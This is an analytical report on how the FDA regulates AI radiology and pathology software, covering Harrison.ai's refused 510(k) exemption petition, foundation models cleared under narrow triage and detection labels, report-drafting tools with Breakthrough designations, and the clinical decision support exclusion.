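The rules for pathology devices are in eCFR's *Pathology Instrumentation and Accessories*. Section 864.3700 covers the whole slide imaging system, meaning the scanner together with its viewing and management software. Its maker has to show that pathologists who diagnose from the screen do no worse than with a microscope, by comparing how often each method leads to a major disagreement with the reference diagnosis. Section 864.3750 covers software that gives a pathologist information about the presence,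 location and characteristics of important areas on a slide. The maker has to test it on several scanners, measure how much the results vary between scanners, operators and sites, and test pathologists with and without the software.

Section 864.3750 came from the September 2021 De Novo for Paige Prostate, a cancer-detection program. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* lists a second product in the category, Ibex's Galen Second Read, which the FDA cleared through 510(k) in January 2025. Other tasks have their own regulations, including § 864.3755 for estimating a prostate cancer patient's prognosis and § 864.3900 for screening cervical cells.

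Pathology has far fewer products than radiology. AuntMinnie reports that the FDA's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 AI devices up to December 2025, while the pathology panel reviewed nine. Innolitics used a broader count and found 51 AI devices in pathology and neighbouring fields by April 2026, but most were blood analysers and molecular tests. Only seven analysed whole slides, and four of those were stain-scoring systems from 2004 to 2009. One reason for the gap is that most American laboratories still diagnose from glass slides. Another is the cost of producing evidence, since several pathologists may have to re-read each slide to establish the right answer.

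### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai sells a chest X-ray system outside the United States that checks for more than 100 findings. The company's nine US clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. In October 2025 the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on Harrison.ai's behalf to let experienced makers skip the 510(k) for new products that do triage, detection, diagnosis, or detection plus diagnosis. Rubrum argued that American rules had created an "innovation gap" with Europe, because companies limited their products to narrow tasks for the American market.

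Under the petition, a company would have qualified with one earlier clearance. A triage clearance would have counted only towards new triage products. A clearance in any of the other three types would have counted towards new products in all three, on the grounds that their special controls were "largely aligned", according to Carey in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. A company with cleared software for spotting tooth decay could therefore have launched a program that grades breast lesions without any FDA review of the new product.

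In exchange, companies would have had to monitor performance after launch, make the AI's results exportable, and sell only to sites that train their users. The existing special controls would still have applied, but companies would have judged for themselves whether they met them. The petition also argued that this freedom would let companies test many findings in one study, which is closer to how radiologists work.

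The FDA can exempt a class II device type from the 510(k) requirement if it decides that a 510(k) isn't needed to assure safety and effectiveness. It generally considers whether the type has a history of false claims or inherent risks, whether the features that make it safe are well established, whether users would notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone (or the change would add little risk), and whether changes could move the device into another class. The agency had 180 days to reply to the petition, or the law would have treated it as granted.

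Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America, in its letter RSNA (2026), agreed that the petition identified real problems but called the exemption potentially harmful. It noted that radiology AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or putting the queue in the wrong order, and that a model's accuracy depends on the patients, the scanner and the disease. A company that does well in mammography may do badly with lung nodules. The society also thought monitoring after launch was too weak to replace review. It preferred that the FDA require change control plans, in which makers set out future updates in advance.

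The American College of Radiology (2026) passed on its members' concerns about the petition, including that hospitals would have to check products at their own expense, but did not reject it outright. It listed conditions that should apply if the FDA granted it. Under those conditions, a company would need an earlier clearance for the same type of device, in a related kind of imaging, with technology of similar risk. Clearance of a narrow neural network would not exempt a product built on a general-purpose foundation model unless the new product performs "a similar task-specific function".

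Vendors disagreed about the petition. Lunit and Quibim supported it, and Quibim argued that single-finding clearances don't match how radiologists read, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. RevealDx, which makes RevealAI-Lung, asked the FDA to reject the petition entirely, although its new clearance would probably have qualified it for the exemption.

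### The refusal

The FDA refused the petition for a 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. It wrote that an earlier clearance may not show that a company is skilled even in the processes behind the cleared device, let alone those for a future one. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency said each new use needs its own knowledge of the clinical workflow, its own data and its own method of establishing the right answer. The agency also said the petition would have left it no way to evaluate each company's plan for monitoring after launch. Al-Faruque (2026) noted in *This Week at FDA* that the agency also argued it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

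The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. After a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell without a biopsy whether a spot the software marked is cancer. If the software began marking too many healthy breasts, women could have unnecessary biopsies before anyone noticed the pattern.

The petition had a fair textual argument that the types are interchangeable, because the rules for detection and diagnosis software use nearly the same words and both require evidence of better reading. The FDA answered that the two types need different studies. Detection software has to find abnormalities that nobody has pointed out, so its maker must test whether it marks the right places and leaves healthy tissue unmarked. Diagnosis software scores a finding the user has already picked out, so its maker must test whether the score separates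 harmful findings from harmless ones, which requires a confirmed diagnosis for each. A program could therefore be good at one task and poor at the other. The FDA's argument is convincing here, but it is weaker when a company wants to add a closely related finding to a product it already sells for the same scan and the same role.

According to the letter, the FDA had put on hold every submission for the devices it cleared under one product code over several years, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the makers already had a clearance for similar software, which the FDA cited as evidence that experience doesn't guarantee good testing. Harrison.ai, in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, replied that if every submission fails at first, the standard itself may need another look. The FDA eventually cleared these devices, so the dispute depends on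 what changed during the holds. The reviews protected patients if companies fixed faulty tests or dropped claims they couldn't support, but Harrison.ai has a case if they mostly supplied more paperwork. The company also says that the FDA doesn't systematically track how often makers remove findings from a product in response to its feedback. That information would help settle the question.

Harrison.ai now wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone, instead of reader studies, as the main evidence. The American College of Radiology made a similar suggestion for exempted products, provided that only people qualified to read the images unaided could use them. Both proposals would make it much cheaper to test a product with 100 findings. Both also rely on the assumption that an expert will usually reject a wrong mark, which a reader study is needed to test.

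### Technology and role

The FDA categorizes imaging software mainly by its role in the reading. The definitions of triage, detection and diagnosis software don't specify a type of model, and the pneumothorax model could enter three categories without a change to its weights. In its refusal, the FDA also separated detection from diagnosis by the task and the test each task needs. Even the college's proposed rule against foundation models had an exception for products that do a similar narrow job.

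Technology matters more in a few categories. Section 892.2055, which the FDA added in June 2026, covers only machine-learning software that produces measurements and outlines and has a change control plan. Ordinary image-processing software under § 892.2050 can also measure and outline, so two programs that outline the same organ may fall under different regulations because of how their makers built them and plan to update them. Radiology software under § 892.2090 and pathology software under § 864.3750 both tell a doctor what is present, where it is and what it looks like, but they are in separate categories because their images come from different sources.

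Sorting software by role makes sense because the harm from an error depends on what the radiologist does with the output. But the rules define the role by the maker's label and the software's display, and radiologists may use the output differently. If a radiologist sees a pneumothorax alert before opening an X-ray, the alert could affect the diagnosis as well as the order in which X-rays are read, and the triage rule doesn't require the maker to test for that.

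Software that drafts reports is harder to categorize. It is closest to detection plus diagnosis because it describes findings and their locations. But it also reports what is normal, such as heart size or intact ribs, while § 892.2090 is written for software that reports disease-specific findings.

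## Foundation models cleared under narrow labels

Companies have brought foundation models into these categories by claiming a short, fixed list of findings for each product and leaving the model's other abilities off the label. The best public evidence of this is the summary the FDA posts with each 510(k) clearance. The company writes the summary, so readers can compare how it describes the same software to the FDA and to customers.

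### Aidoc's rib-fracture tool

The FDA cleared this tool on 11 December 2024 as triage software, with Aidoc's earlier rib-fracture tool as its predicate. It alerts clinicians to CT scans that seem to show three or more recent rib fractures. According to the FDA summary, Aidoc ran the software alone on 308 stored scans from five American sites, after three senior radiologists had decided which ones showed the fractures. The software flagged 95.2 per cent of the scans with the fractures (sensitivity) and correctly left 95.1 per cent of the others unflagged (specificity). The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.972, against a goal of 0.95. AUC is the probability that the software scores a random scan with the fractures higher than a random scan without them.

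Aidoc also reported that 68.3 per cent of alerts would be correct. At that sensitivity and specificity, this would hold only if about one scan in ten showed three or more fractures. As with the pneumothorax alerts, the share of correct alerts would be much lower where the condition is rarer.

Aidoc's announcement, which The ICE Community carried, describes a new version built on the CARE1 foundation model and presents the clearance as a milestone for such models. In the public summary, a table comparing the new tool with its predicate describes both algorithms as an AI algorithm "with database of images". Aidoc told the FDA that the tools differ mostly in the algorithm's training and performance. Both accounts can be true, since moving to a foundation model is a change in training. The summary is also only a small part of a submission, so the FDA's reviewers may have known more.

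### Eleven findings in one product

On 7 January 2026 the FDA cleared a triage tool from Aidoc that checks CT scans of the trunk for 11 urgent conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction, a torn spleen and a broken pelvis. The predicate was Aidoc's tool for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. In the FDA summary, Aidoc describes both tools as "fine tuned from a foundation model" and the base model as locked, meaning that it doesn't change in use. Innolitics points out that the aortic tool's summary, from May 2025, described only a deep learning algorithm trained on labelled images. The aortic tool's foundation model therefore entered the public record when Aidoc used that tool as a predicate. By then both products shared it, which made it easier to argue that the new technology raised no different questions of safety.

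Aidoc tested each condition on 280 scans, about half of them positive. Because it used many scans for more than one condition, it needed 1,769 scans instead of 3,080. The scans came from six American sites, and three radiologists again determined which were positive. Sensitivity ranged from 94.0 per cent for kidney stones that block urine to 99.3 per cent for spleen injuries, and specificity from 95.7 per cent for abscesses to 99.3 per cent for two other conditions. The software took 45 seconds on average to send an alert, compared with 10.7 seconds for the aortic tool. Aidoc argued that both save a similar amount of time, which is reasonable if scans wait in the queue for many minutes.

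Aidoc then reused the design for a triage tool covering four more CT findings. The FDA cleared it in early 2026 with the same predicate and 280 scans per finding. The summaries also appear to reuse text. The conclusion for the 11-condition tool mentions incidental pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that neither the tool nor its predicate detects.

The company's announcement, *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), gives a mean sensitivity of 97 per cent ("up to 98.5%") and a mean specificity of 98 per cent ("up to 99.7%"). The tool has five settings, and averaging the FDA summary's figures over the 11 conditions shows where these numbers come from.

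| Setting | Mean sensitivity (%) | Mean specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity | 98.5 | 92.8 |
| Default | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| Highest specificity | 92.1 | 99.7 |

The two "up to" figures come from opposite settings, so a hospital cannot get both at once. Aidoc also claims roughly ten times fewer false alerts than the best single-condition tools. Its own rib-fracture tool wrongly flags 4.9 per cent of scans without rib fractures. At the default setting, the new tool wrongly flags an average of 2.4 per cent per condition, about half the rib-fracture tool's rate. At the highest-specificity setting the average falls to 0.3 per cent, but the tool also misses more patients.

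### How false alarms add up

A radiologist experiences false alarms per scan, and each extra condition gives the software another chance to raise one. If the errors for different conditions are independent, the chance that a scan with none of the $n$ conditions gets at least one flag is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the specificity for condition $i$. With 11 conditions at 98 per cent each, the product is 0.98 multiplied by itself 11 times, or 0.80, so the software would flag about 20 per cent of scans that have none of the conditions. At 99.7 per cent each, it would flag about 3 per cent. Aidoc's actual specificities give 24 per cent at the default setting, 56 per cent at the highest-sensitivity setting and between 3 and 4 per cent at the highest-specificity setting.

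Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show one of the conditions. At the default setting, the software would flag about 97 of these and about 213 of the other 900, so fewer than a third of the flagged scans would deserve priority. At the highest-specificity setting, it would flag about 92 real cases and 31 others, so about three quarters of the flagged scans would deserve priority. A busy emergency department may reasonably accept five more missed cases in exchange for a much shorter priority list, because radiologists still read the missed scans in turn.

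The estimate of 24 per cent assumes that false alarms for the 11 conditions occur independently. If they all fell on the same scans, the default setting would flag only about 4 per cent of scans without any of the conditions, the rate for abscesses alone. If no two fell on the same scan, it would flag about 27 per cent. The true rate could therefore be much lower than 24 per cent, but not much higher. Overlap is likely, since blur from a moving patient, metal implants or recent surgery could cause false alarms for several organs at once.

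The test scans also differ from ordinary ones, because Aidoc's negative scans for a given condition included patients with inflammation, tumours and injuries as well as people with normal scans. A patient with appendicitis could count as a negative for diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall. If the software confused the two, the result would count as a false alarm, even though the scan belonged at the front of the queue. Specificity on truly normal scans may therefore be higher than reported. The FDA summary reports accuracy by condition, so a hospital can't tell from it how many of its scans the tool would flag in total. Aidoc could calculate that total for its test set without collecting new scans.

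### a2z-Unified-Triage and DeepHealth's Chest XRay

a2z Radiology AI, a Boston company, won clearance in November 2025 for triage software that flags seven conditions on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The predicate was a head CT tool from Annalise, a subsidiary of Harrison.ai. Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025) takes this as evidence that a different body part need not prevent a finding of substantial equivalence, provided the software does the same job and raises the same safety questions.

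Unlike Aidoc, a2z tested every condition on one set of scans, 675 from 643 patients at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan and a third settled disagreements. For five conditions, including inflammation of the gallbladder and of the pancreas, the AUC was between 0.976 and 0.995. The goal for the other two was easier to meet, with sensitivity and specificity above 80 per cent. For free air in the abdomen, the software caught 100 of 112 cases and wrongly flagged about one in nine of the remaining scans. If false alarms for different conditions were independent, the software would flag about 29 per cent of scans with none of the seven conditions, based on the published specificities (at the balanced setting for six of them).

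In Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (2025), the co-founder Pranav Rajpurkar describes "a generalist system that could scale across conditions", and the chief executive, Samir Rajpurkar, promises more than seven. The FDA summary describes ordinary deep learning. Neither text uses the term "foundation model", so Innolitics is inferring when it describes the product as a generalist core inside a constrained shell, though its analysis does explain what the shell does. The FDA also authorised a change control plan that lets a2z add training data, adjust the model and accept more scan formats. The plan doesn't cover new conditions, so a2z will probably have to return to the FDA to add each one.

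DeepHealth's Chest XRay, announced in September 2026, is detection software that marks suspicious areas in four categories: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities of the central chest, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the same underlying model already runs in a European product that analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year. The company describes the American product as a precise use of a broadly trained model and a platform for later tools.

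That announcement covers the model more than evidence that it helps radiologists, which detection software must have. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports the clearance without accuracy figures. The closest public evidence is for ChestView US, detection software by the French firm Gleamer, which DeepHealth's parent company, RadNet, bought in 2026. The FDA cleared ChestView US in February 2025 under a label with the same four categories. Innolitics reports that in a reader study of 240 cases, the software raised the AUC of emergency doctors by 0.158 and that of radiologists by 0.057. Those results show that software with such a label can help readers, especially less specialised ones, but they don't show how well DeepHealth's model performs.

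The four categories are broad, so a short label can cover more diseases than it lists. "Pleural space abnormality" covers both a collapsed lung and fluid around it, so the software can mark either without recommending a diagnosis. Broad categories also make testing coarser, because a good result for the whole category could hide poor detection of small collapsed lungs.

### Pathology

When Innolitics surveyed the field in May 2026, the companies with the best-known pathology foundation models had not yet put them into FDA-authorised products.

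| Product | FDA decision | Foundation model inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate, cancer detection | De Novo, September 2021 | No. It predates Paige's Virchow model. |
| Ibex Galen Second Read, same category | 510(k), January 2025 | Not among the 14 devices that Innolitics identified. |
| PathAI AISight Dx, slide viewer | 510(k) | No. The clearance covers no diagnostic AI. |
| ArteraAI Prostate, prognosis | De Novo, July 2025 | Partly. It uses self-supervised learning, but the summary does not use the term. |

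Paige Prostate uses multiple instance learning, which needs only a diagnosis for each whole slide. Paige later benchmarked Virchow, its research model, against the authorised product. PathAI also has a foundation model, PLUTO, but its cleared product is for viewing slides.

ArteraAI's software is a borderline case. The company used self-supervised learning to train the encoder, the part that turns a slide into features, much as developers train a pathology foundation model. Whether the encoder counts as a foundation model depends on how broad the training slides were and whether it works for other tasks. Ibex's absence from Innolitics' list is weak evidence that its software doesn't use a foundation model, because the consultancy relied on public documents and companies may not disclose their architecture.

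Innolitics expects companies to move their newer models into products through a new 510(k) or a change control plan. A pathology company could replace an old encoder with Virchow without changing the product's name or the wording of its label.

### The FDA's plan to tag these devices

When it updated its public list of AI devices in July 2025, the FDA wrote that it would "explore methods to identify and tag" devices that contain foundation models, from language models to models that combine several kinds of data (Carey, *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*). Ten months later, Innolitics still described the tagging as planned.

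The agency currently builds its AI list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, a method that would miss most of these devices. Innolitics linked 14 devices to foundation models, but only two of their summaries used the term, both for Aidoc products. Four others mentioned self-supervised learning or a transformer, the neural-network design behind most large models. Innolitics inferred the remaining eight from press releases, research papers or a product's range of findings.

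That count is probably too high. It includes Paige Prostate, which Innolitics itself says uses an older method. A transformer is also not necessarily a foundation model, because a company can train one for a single task. Qure.ai, for example, told the FDA only that it had replaced the encoder in a chest X-ray tool with a transformer. The public record supports a figure between two and 14, and DeepHealth's product came later.

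Innolitics thinks device makers use familiar words to make substantial equivalence easier to show and to keep information from competitors. The firm sells this kind of advice to device companies, so it knows the practice well but also has a reason to present it as clever strategy. To get reliable tags, the FDA would have to ask every applicant about the base model and decide what counts as one. The agency already has each full submission, so the obstacle is more likely defining a base model than getting access to the information.

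### What the narrow label leaves out

One large advantage of a narrow label is that its claims can be checked. Aidoc's claim about appendicitis rests on 280 scans with known answers, and a hospital can repeat the test on its own patients. Companies can also expand their products by adding findings one submission at a time. Qure.ai passed 40 cleared findings in November 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA 510(k) Clearances (qCT Lung and qCT CAC)*). Aidoc is extending CARE to chest X-rays, and its triage tool for lung collapse and for air in the centre of the chest won Breakthrough status in September 2026 (Hall, 2026, *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*). Aidoc is also developing a tool that would draft X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*).

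Even before foundation models existed, labels covered less than companies could build, as Zebra's HealthPNX showed. Now, adding a new head to a good encoder takes little work, so the gap between what the model can detect and what the label lists can grow faster than the FDA can review new findings.

This makes an unflagged scan hard for users to interpret. Acute pancreatitis is on a2z's list but not among Aidoc's 11 conditions, so an unflagged scan means different things in two hospitals with similar-looking software. Aidoc's label makes clinicians responsible for viewing the full images, but the company's announcement calls the product a "safety net". A doctor who trusts that description may review unflagged scans less carefully, and doing so will seem more reasonable as the list covers more conditions.

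Shared faults are a more serious problem, because product-by-product review is bad at finding them. Suppose an encoder represents scans poorly for 2 per cent of patients, perhaps those with an unusual body shape or an uncommon implant, and every head built on it misses disease in that group. Each product's sensitivity would fall by about 2 points, say from 97 to 95 per cent, and each would still meet its goal. The products would all miss the same patients, but a test with 140 positive scans would include only about three from the group, too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

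The 510(k) comparison gives little extra protection against a fault in the base model if the predicate uses the same one, since the fault would not appear as a difference between the two devices. Makers also test accuracy against radiologists' answers, which would still reveal a large fault. The evidence for small faults is so far only reasoning from how the models work, and these products' public files contain no documented case.

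Companies can also share a base model. DeepHealth is partnering with HOPPR to bring HOPPR's model to market, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *DeepHealth partners with HOPPR on foundational AI model*. If one customer found a fault in the base model, other customers might sell affected products without knowing it. A tag with the base model's name and version would let the FDA find those products and warn their makers. If the tag recorded only that a device contains a foundation model, the agency would still have to ask each company which one.

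## Draft reports and the FDA's line between reading images and reading text

Software that drafts a radiologist's report is harder to put under a narrow label than software that sends alerts, partly because a draft contains statements that an alert doesn't. If a triage tool sends no alert about a chest X-ray, a radiologist reads it as usual. But a draft that includes "no pneumothorax, no pleural effusion, heart size normal" contains three claims about the patient, which go into the medical record unless the radiologist deletes them.

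None of the FDA's imaging device types covers draft reports. The closest, detection plus diagnosis, is limited to disease-specific findings, but a draft report also describes normal anatomy, compares the image with earlier ones and ranks the findings in a closing impression. A maker would struggle to find a predicate device with that intended use, so a De Novo request seems the likelier route to market.

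Report drafting also changes what makers have to test. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) explains that they have usually had to show that their software catches one particular finding. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told Palmer that report drafting has to be "highly specific" as well. False findings add up across conditions, as they do with the 11-condition triage tool. If a model can report 100 findings and wrongly reports each one on 1 per cent of normal X-rays, and the errors are independent, about 63 per cent of its drafts for normal X-rays will contain a false finding. At 0.1 per cent each, about 10 per cent will. Louis Blankemeier, chief executive of the start-up Cognita, told Palmer that testing every finding would be "infeasible".

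A manufacturer can reduce the problem by limiting the system to a fixed list of findings. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) describe a system that checks CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis for 63 findings and writes preliminary text into a structured template. The list is nine times as long as the one on the label of the cleared triage tool from a2z, the company Rajpurkar runs. The radiologist still has to look for anything outside the 63 findings.

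### Three designations and no authorisation

Three companies have announced Breakthrough Device designations for report-drafting software. The designation gives developers faster and closer contact with FDA reviewers but doesn't allow them to sell the product.

Cognita received the first of these Breakthrough Device designations, which Hall (2026) reported on 5 March 2026 in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*. Its model, Cognita CXR, is a VLM that drafts chest X-ray findings for a radiologist to review and finalise. Cognita belongs to Radiology Partners, the largest radiology practice in the United States, so the group that builds the model also has radiologists who could use it. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, the subsidiary that houses Cognita, announced that the designation covers "multiple critical indications" but did not name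 them.

Aidoc (2026) followed on 25 June with First Read, built on the same architecture as its abdominal CT triage tool. The designation covers four life-threatening findings, but Aidoc plans to include more than 100 and declined to give Healthcare Dive the full list. The FDA will have to decide what to do about the rest. A draft limited to four findings would save a radiologist little work, but adding the others would require much more evidence.

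Harrison.ai, whose petition the FDA had refused in April, announced its Breakthrough Device designation in late November. Its software uses the current image, earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's clinical history. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), only 16 per cent of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation.

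Palmer reported in June that the FDA had authorised none of these drafting tools, and Harrison.ai still described its own as investigational in November. Radiologists already use some of them on real patients, in research that an institutional review board (an ethics committee) has approved. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut, for example, planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. Using a language model evidently does not in itself prevent clearance. On the day of Aidoc's announcement, according to Healthcare Dive, UpDoc received clearance for a device that uses language models to contact patients between visits and can adjust insulin doses within limits a physician has set.

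In pathology, Modella AI's PathChat DX, an assistant that combines slide images with clinical data, also has a Breakthrough designation, according to Scientist Live's *FDA expedites Modella AI PathChat DX development*.

### The decision support exclusion

Radiology departments can nevertheless buy some report-writing software today, because Congress took part of the field out of device law. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The agency's reading of it is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document. A software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

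1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
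4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the image criterion, any product that interprets scans is a device. The FDA counts pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, as well as ordinary pictures analysed for a medical purpose. Analysis includes measuring something or identifying a structure as normal or abnormal, so a program that only wrote "normal chest X-ray" would still be a device.

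The FDA reads the information criterion as covering the kind of facts that clinicians exchange when they discuss a patient. A radiologist's report qualifies, as does a summary of what legally marketed detection software found, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present". A nodule is therefore image data until a radiologist reports it or legally marketed software marks it, after which it is medical information.

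The FDA reads the recommendation criterion as covering software that lists several possible diagnoses or treatments, but not software that gives one specific answer. The agency regards a single answer as directing the clinician's judgement.

The review criterion may be the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that makers describe the inputs, algorithm, development data and validation results in plain language, and that the output identify missing or unexpected data. A maker can do all this and still be unable to explain why the model chose a particular sentence. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion outright, because clinicians have no time to check it and, according to the FDA, time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion.

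On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on software that gives a single recommendation, and it reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets every other criterion. One of its examples is software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed report summary, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines, for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the FDA would have regulated this software under the 2022 guidance, and that the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases".

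The relaxation is weaker than the exclusion. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA kept its interpretation of the statute and only chose not to enforce it here. Software that gives a single answer is still a device, and the agency could reverse the policy by revising a nonbinding document. Covington also notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should judge whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate.

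### One model, three inputs

Suppose a hospital's vision-language model can read both images and text, and a patient has a chest CT showing a solid 7-millimetre nodule in the right lung. The vendor could offer the model for use with images, text or both without changing its weights.

| The model receives | The model writes | Criterion it fails | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CT only | A full draft report | Images, information | Device that needs FDA authorisation |
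| The radiologist's notes only | The same findings in report form | None, if the radiologist can review the basis | Not a device |
| The radiologist's notes only | The findings plus one guideline-based recommendation, such as a follow-up CT | Recommendations | Device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules |
| The notes and the CT | A report with a measurement or finding taken from the CT | Images | Device that needs FDA authorisation |

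The last row applies even if the model adds only the nodule's diameter and the radiologist supplied everything else. FDA staff gave this answer in a webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), which lists the version that also analyses the image as failing the image criterion. Harrison.ai's software belongs in this row because it reads the scan along with the patient's history and earlier reports.

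Software that works from text isn't automatically exempt. Faruq and Deoras say the summary tool fails the information criterion if it bases its recommendation on sources that nobody can verify. Software that reads a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug, or to move the patient to a major stroke centre, is a device because its instruction is specific and urgent. The FDA also gives the example of software that uses mammography reports to suggest follow-up options. Its suggestions aren't urgent and include several options, but the software is a device because its maker doesn't adequately disclose which parts of the record it uses or what drove the result.

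Drawing the line at the image makes sense because a radiologist who has written notes has already looked at the scan and can check the model's text against what they saw. A draft generated from the image may contain findings the radiologist has yet to notice or rule out. But a text-only model can also make claims about the image. Since reports often mention lymph nodes, it might add "no enlarged lymph nodes" to notes that never mentioned them, and nobody would have checked. That error alone wouldn't make the product a device, because the exclusion depends on what the maker intends the software to do.

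When a product has several functions, the FDA assesses the device functions. A vendor could therefore sell the notes-only tool now and add image reading once that function is authorised. Customers would see the same interface, but the evidence behind the text would be different.

### Drafts assembled from other models' findings

HOPPR, which also supplies foundation models to device makers, began selling a tool called Presto in June 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026), Presto takes findings from AI models that the practice selects and places them in each radiologist's report template. It works with any vision-language model, whether open-source, commercial or built in-house.

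Presto's legal position depends on where its findings come from. If they come from a cleared detection product that the practice uses as labelled, they already count as medical information, and arranging them in sentences looks much like the notes-only case. If they come from a VLM that the FDA hasn't authorised, an unauthorised product is reading the scan, whatever the status of the software that writes the report. AuntMinnie's *HOPPR expands medical imaging AI portfolio with chest x-ray model* reports that HOPPR itself offers developers a model that turns chest X-rays into narrative text. A practice that connected such a model to Presto would have a two-part system very like First Read. None of the 32 device examples in the FDA's guidance covers that arrangement.

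Presto also copies measurements from bone-density images. The scanner has already calculated and printed these numbers, so the software only has to recognise the characters. This is literally processing a medical image, though it involves no interpretation. Copying the numbers can be useful without a generative model. AuntMinnie's *AI system cuts DEXA turnaround time, improves reports* describes a system that reads the printed numbers and drafts the report with fixed rules. At two academic sites, the median time from scan to signed report fell from 2.40 to 0.96 hours.

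Drafting is safer if the radiologist confirms the findings first. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes a design that generates the impression from confirmed findings, or at least from findings linked to evidence, and marks whether each passage came from an AI model, a measurement, an earlier report or the radiologist. This brings the writing step close to the FDA's notes-only example, but the software that suggests the findings remains a device.

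### Time saved

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), the largest test in ordinary care, found one of the smaller savings. It followed 11,980 X-ray readings at Northwestern Medicine in which radiologists worked from AI drafts. Documentation was 15.5 per cent more efficient, and other radiologists' ratings of the reports' accuracy and text quality did not change. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports a saving of over 63 hours, which reduced the work from about 79 radiologist shifts to 67. The researchers did not randomise the readings, so the radiologists or cases in the two groups may have differed.

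Sridharan, Png and colleagues found a much larger effect in Singapore with a tool that assembles reports. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays unaided, then read them again after a four-week break. The second time, detection software from Lunit proposed findings, the radiologist accepted or rejected each one, and another program put the accepted findings into a template. The median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For normal X-rays it fell to 12 seconds.

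That comparison probably overstates the software's benefit. Every radiologist did the unaided session first, so some may have remembered cases, and different computer systems timed the two sessions. The researchers also did not measure whether the faster reports were as accurate. The pattern is plausible, though, because a normal X-ray needs little editing. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, includes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI shortened reading time only for those it classified as normal.

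Smaller studies and company figures fall between these results. In another study from the same review, AI drafts cut chest X-ray reading from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, but the corresponding author worked for the model's developer. In the developers' own study of *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a model for CT, readers recorded their own times, which fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes per scan. Harrison.ai reports a 49 per cent reduction from a pilot study, and Mosaic reports an 18 per cent gain in efficiency from internal data on Cognita CXR.

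### Errors caught and errors introduced

Drafts can help radiologists detect abnormalities. In the study with the developer's employee, radiologists' sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) rose from 84.3 to 90.8 per cent. Less experienced readers may benefit more broadly. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a prospective study in which junior radiologists who edited AI drafts had a mean report quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist corrected every report before it reached a patient, so the study shows that the reports were better before correction, but not necessarily that patients received better care.

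Harrison.ai reports that, in its internal validation, its drafts contained 63 per cent of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, averaged over 14 important findings. A radiologist could have caught these with the draft, but may still delete a correct finding. The figure also doesn't measure how many false findings the drafts contained.

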